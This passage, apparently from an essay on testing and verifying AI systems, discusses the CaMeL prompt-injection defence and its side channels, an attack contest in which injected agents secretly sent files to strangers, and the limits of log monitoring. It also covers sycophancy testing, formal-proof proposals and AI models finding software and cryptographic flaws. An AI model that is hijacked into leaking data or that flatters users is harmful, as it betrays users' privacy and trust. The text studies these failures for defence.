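If an attacker has put instructions in the email, the second model may return the attacker's address. But the email can't add a step to the plan, because the first model never receives it. In 2023, Willison had proposed dividing the work between two models, but that alone doesn't protect against a wrong address. CaMeL adds labels and policies, which can stop the program from sending the minutes to someone who isn't allowed to have them.

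The guarantee depends on the program and its policies, which engineers can specify and check, and not on how well either model resists manipulation. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

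Someone also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking users for permission, and users may start approving everything. And CaMeL doesn't check whether a text is true, so if an email gives the wrong date for a meeting, a summary of the email will too.

CaMeL can also leak private data through side channels because, as with processors, controlling where data goes is easier than controlling everything it affects. A plan might repeat a visible action a number of times that depends on private data, or stop with an error for only some values. An outsider who observes this can learn something about the data without receiving any labeled value. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this problem themselves and offer a stricter mode that tracks more of these dependencies but further reduces usefulness.

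After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues called for defences of this general kind, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing what it does next. They argued that training models to resist attacks would not be enough, because some attacks worked against many models. The attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44–81% of the time, depending on the model.

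### Watching the product in use

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users before everyone else gets it. This tests the real combination of model, tools and serving software on a much larger scale than a laboratory can. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it, while a staged release covering a million conversations should include about 100 cases.

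User reports reveal a failure only if someone recognises it. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update missed the problem because users liked the new version, and the complaints about Anthropic's faulty service looked at first like the usual variation. User reports work best when the failure is obvious to the person it affects. They are nearly useless for detecting the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, most of which had to leave no sign in the reply, so a user whose assistant had secretly sent a file to a stranger would not know to report it.

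Companies can look for hidden failures by monitoring what their products do. An agent's record of tool use would show that it had sent the file, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. They leave open whether automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning or internal activity would detect such attacks. OpenAI found with its agents' message board that collecting the evidence isn't enough if nobody examines it.

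Finding failures this way means some users suffer them first. That may be acceptable when the failure is a bad answer or the wrong tone, because a company can quickly restore an earlier version of its service. But restoring the old version doesn't recover stolen data, so it isn't acceptable for data theft.

### What counts as a failure?

All of these methods except CaMeL need an oracle, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what people want from an AI model. A processor's architecture defines what 2 + 2 should be, but nothing comparable defines how encouraging a model should be when someone shows it a weak business plan. OpenAI's specification prohibited sycophancy but could not define exactly where encouragement becomes flattery, and two reasonable people may disagree about a particular reply.

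The processor architecture gave engineers an exact specification to extend, even though it left out timing. Once researchers knew they needed noninterference, they could state it as a formula. Goals for AI systems such as "be honest" and "respect the user's wishes" are harder to state as formulas, and they can conflict.

Some parts of an AI product are easier to specify than others. Engineers can specify which files an assistant may open, which addresses it may write to, and whether its serving software should give the same result on two kinds of chip. Automatic checks work well for these requirements, which is why the contests could mostly use a program to detect forbidden actions. The lack of a specification is mainly a problem for the learned part of the product, and for failures such as flattery, manipulation or poor judgement.

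Testers can sometimes get around the gap by comparing answers instead of grading them, as Revizor compares runs of one program with different data. For example, a tester can show a model the same poem in many conversations and say in half of them that the user wrote it. If the poem gets more praise in those conversations, the model is flattering the user, and the tester can tell this without knowing how good the poem is. This tests a kind of noninterference, because who wrote the poem shouldn't affect the assessment. But the tester has to think of varying the authorship, and the method works only for details that clearly shouldn't matter. Many details, such as the user's age or expertise, should affect an answer somewhat, and then the tester again has to judge how much.

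### Should AI systems come with proofs?

Some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before using it for anything dangerous. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a plan for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
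- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The main argument for formal guarantees is that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. A capable system will meet situations that nobody tested, and some failures would be too serious to learn from afterwards. A proof covers every situation that the world model describes. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a certain harm. Developers can begin with weaker versions of each component.

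Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI any time soon. Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules that a prover could use. To prove that a system will never help cause an epidemic, for example, someone would need a reliable mathematical model of how molecules affect human bodies and how people behave. Even with the right rules, the prover would need accurate data on the starting conditions. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve enough to solve these problems in time.

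The limits of seL4's proofs support Dickson's central point, though those proofs are still useful within their stated assumptions.

Ammann (2025) defended the plan in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a guarantee doesn't require a complete model of the world because developers can apply the method to narrower uses where a good enough model is possible. That is a fair answer for an AI system that controls a power grid or writes software, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, which people can ask about anything.

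Dickson's doubt about help from AI now looks too pessimistic, at least for writing proofs, because AI agents have since written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If proofs become much easier to write, engineers could verify many more of the ordinary programs around a model, such as the one that enforces CaMeL's policies. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and writing proofs faster doesn't provide one. Nobody has stated a requirement like "don't manipulate the user" as exactly as Fermat stated his theorem in the seventeenth century.

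### AI models as finders of flaws

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, where the oracle is often clear. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source programs. Anthropic's staff or outside researchers confirmed every one. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had combined four vulnerabilities into one attack on a web browser. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five more attacks that combine vulnerabilities, found with an unreleased model, in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux.

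The following month, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported a flaw closer to the hardware, in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. The flaw came from an incorrect length calculation written in April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). While a machine was starting up over the network, an attacker on the network could use the flaw to run code on it before the operating system loaded. The project that maintains EDK II rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

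Google had found the flaw first, in May, with a system built on its Gemini models that checked and filtered possible findings before an engineer saw them. Anthropic's unreleased model found it independently in early September by reading the code, without test tools or crash records. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked. Several groups found the same processor flaws within months of each other in 2017, and this may become more common now that companies use similar models to search the same code.

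*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that maintainers revised the code four times without catching the error, and that auditors and fuzzing projects also missed it. That makes the discovery more impressive. But according to The Hacker News, the package containing the code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, so nobody had been responsible for looking for errors since then.

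The firmware flaw is a single wrong calculation. The browser attacks, which the model built by combining separate flaws, are closer to emergent failures because they depend on the combination. But neither result shows that models can find a failure in which every part works as specified.

The best evidence that models can find faults in a design, rather than in its implementation, comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether anyone could find a usable one. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected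 number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody uses HAWK yet.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly credited an AI model with discovering a flaw in a commercial processor. Chipmakers may have used AI to find some flaws and fixed them without saying how they found them. Outside researchers can give a model the source code of a browser, but not the design of a commercial chip. The model would have to experiment on the finished chip, as people and fuzzers do, or start with open designs such as BOOM and XiangShan.

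### Could a model have found Spectre?

Asking a current model to rediscover Spectre would prove little, because its training data describes Spectre. A fair test would need a capable model trained only on text from before mid-2017 and given a real computer to experiment on. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The HAWK result is a reason to think such a model could succeed. By the end of 2016, researchers had published most of the findings needed for Spectre and Meltdown, just as mathematicians had already shown what an attack on HAWK would need. Mythos Preview first reviewed the literature extensively and then tested its ideas by experiment, roughly as Fogh and the Graz team did.

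Spectre would also have been easy to confirm, because a tester can put a known secret in memory and see whether the attack recovers it. Anthropic could similarly check the HAWK attack by running it. Mythos Preview also found a faster theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type, but even that attack is far too slow to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

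The AES work also gives a reason for doubt. At first the model produced reports that there was nothing easy to find, because AES is the most-studied cipher of its kind, and an Anthropic researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. The Graz team had at first dismissed Meltdown on similar grounds. Even in the HAWK project, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. A model trained on what engineers wrote before 2017 would probably have absorbed their confidence in processors along with their knowledge.

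The outcome would therefore have depended heavily on the instructions. If someone had repeatedly asked a model as capable as Mythos Preview to find any way, including through timing, for one program to learn another's data, it would probably have found Meltdown, since Fogh came close with one experiment on a laptop. Spectre also required the idea of misleading the branch predictor on purpose, but predictor research from 2016 pointed toward it. A model asked only to check whether processors returned the right results would have had no reason to report either flaw.
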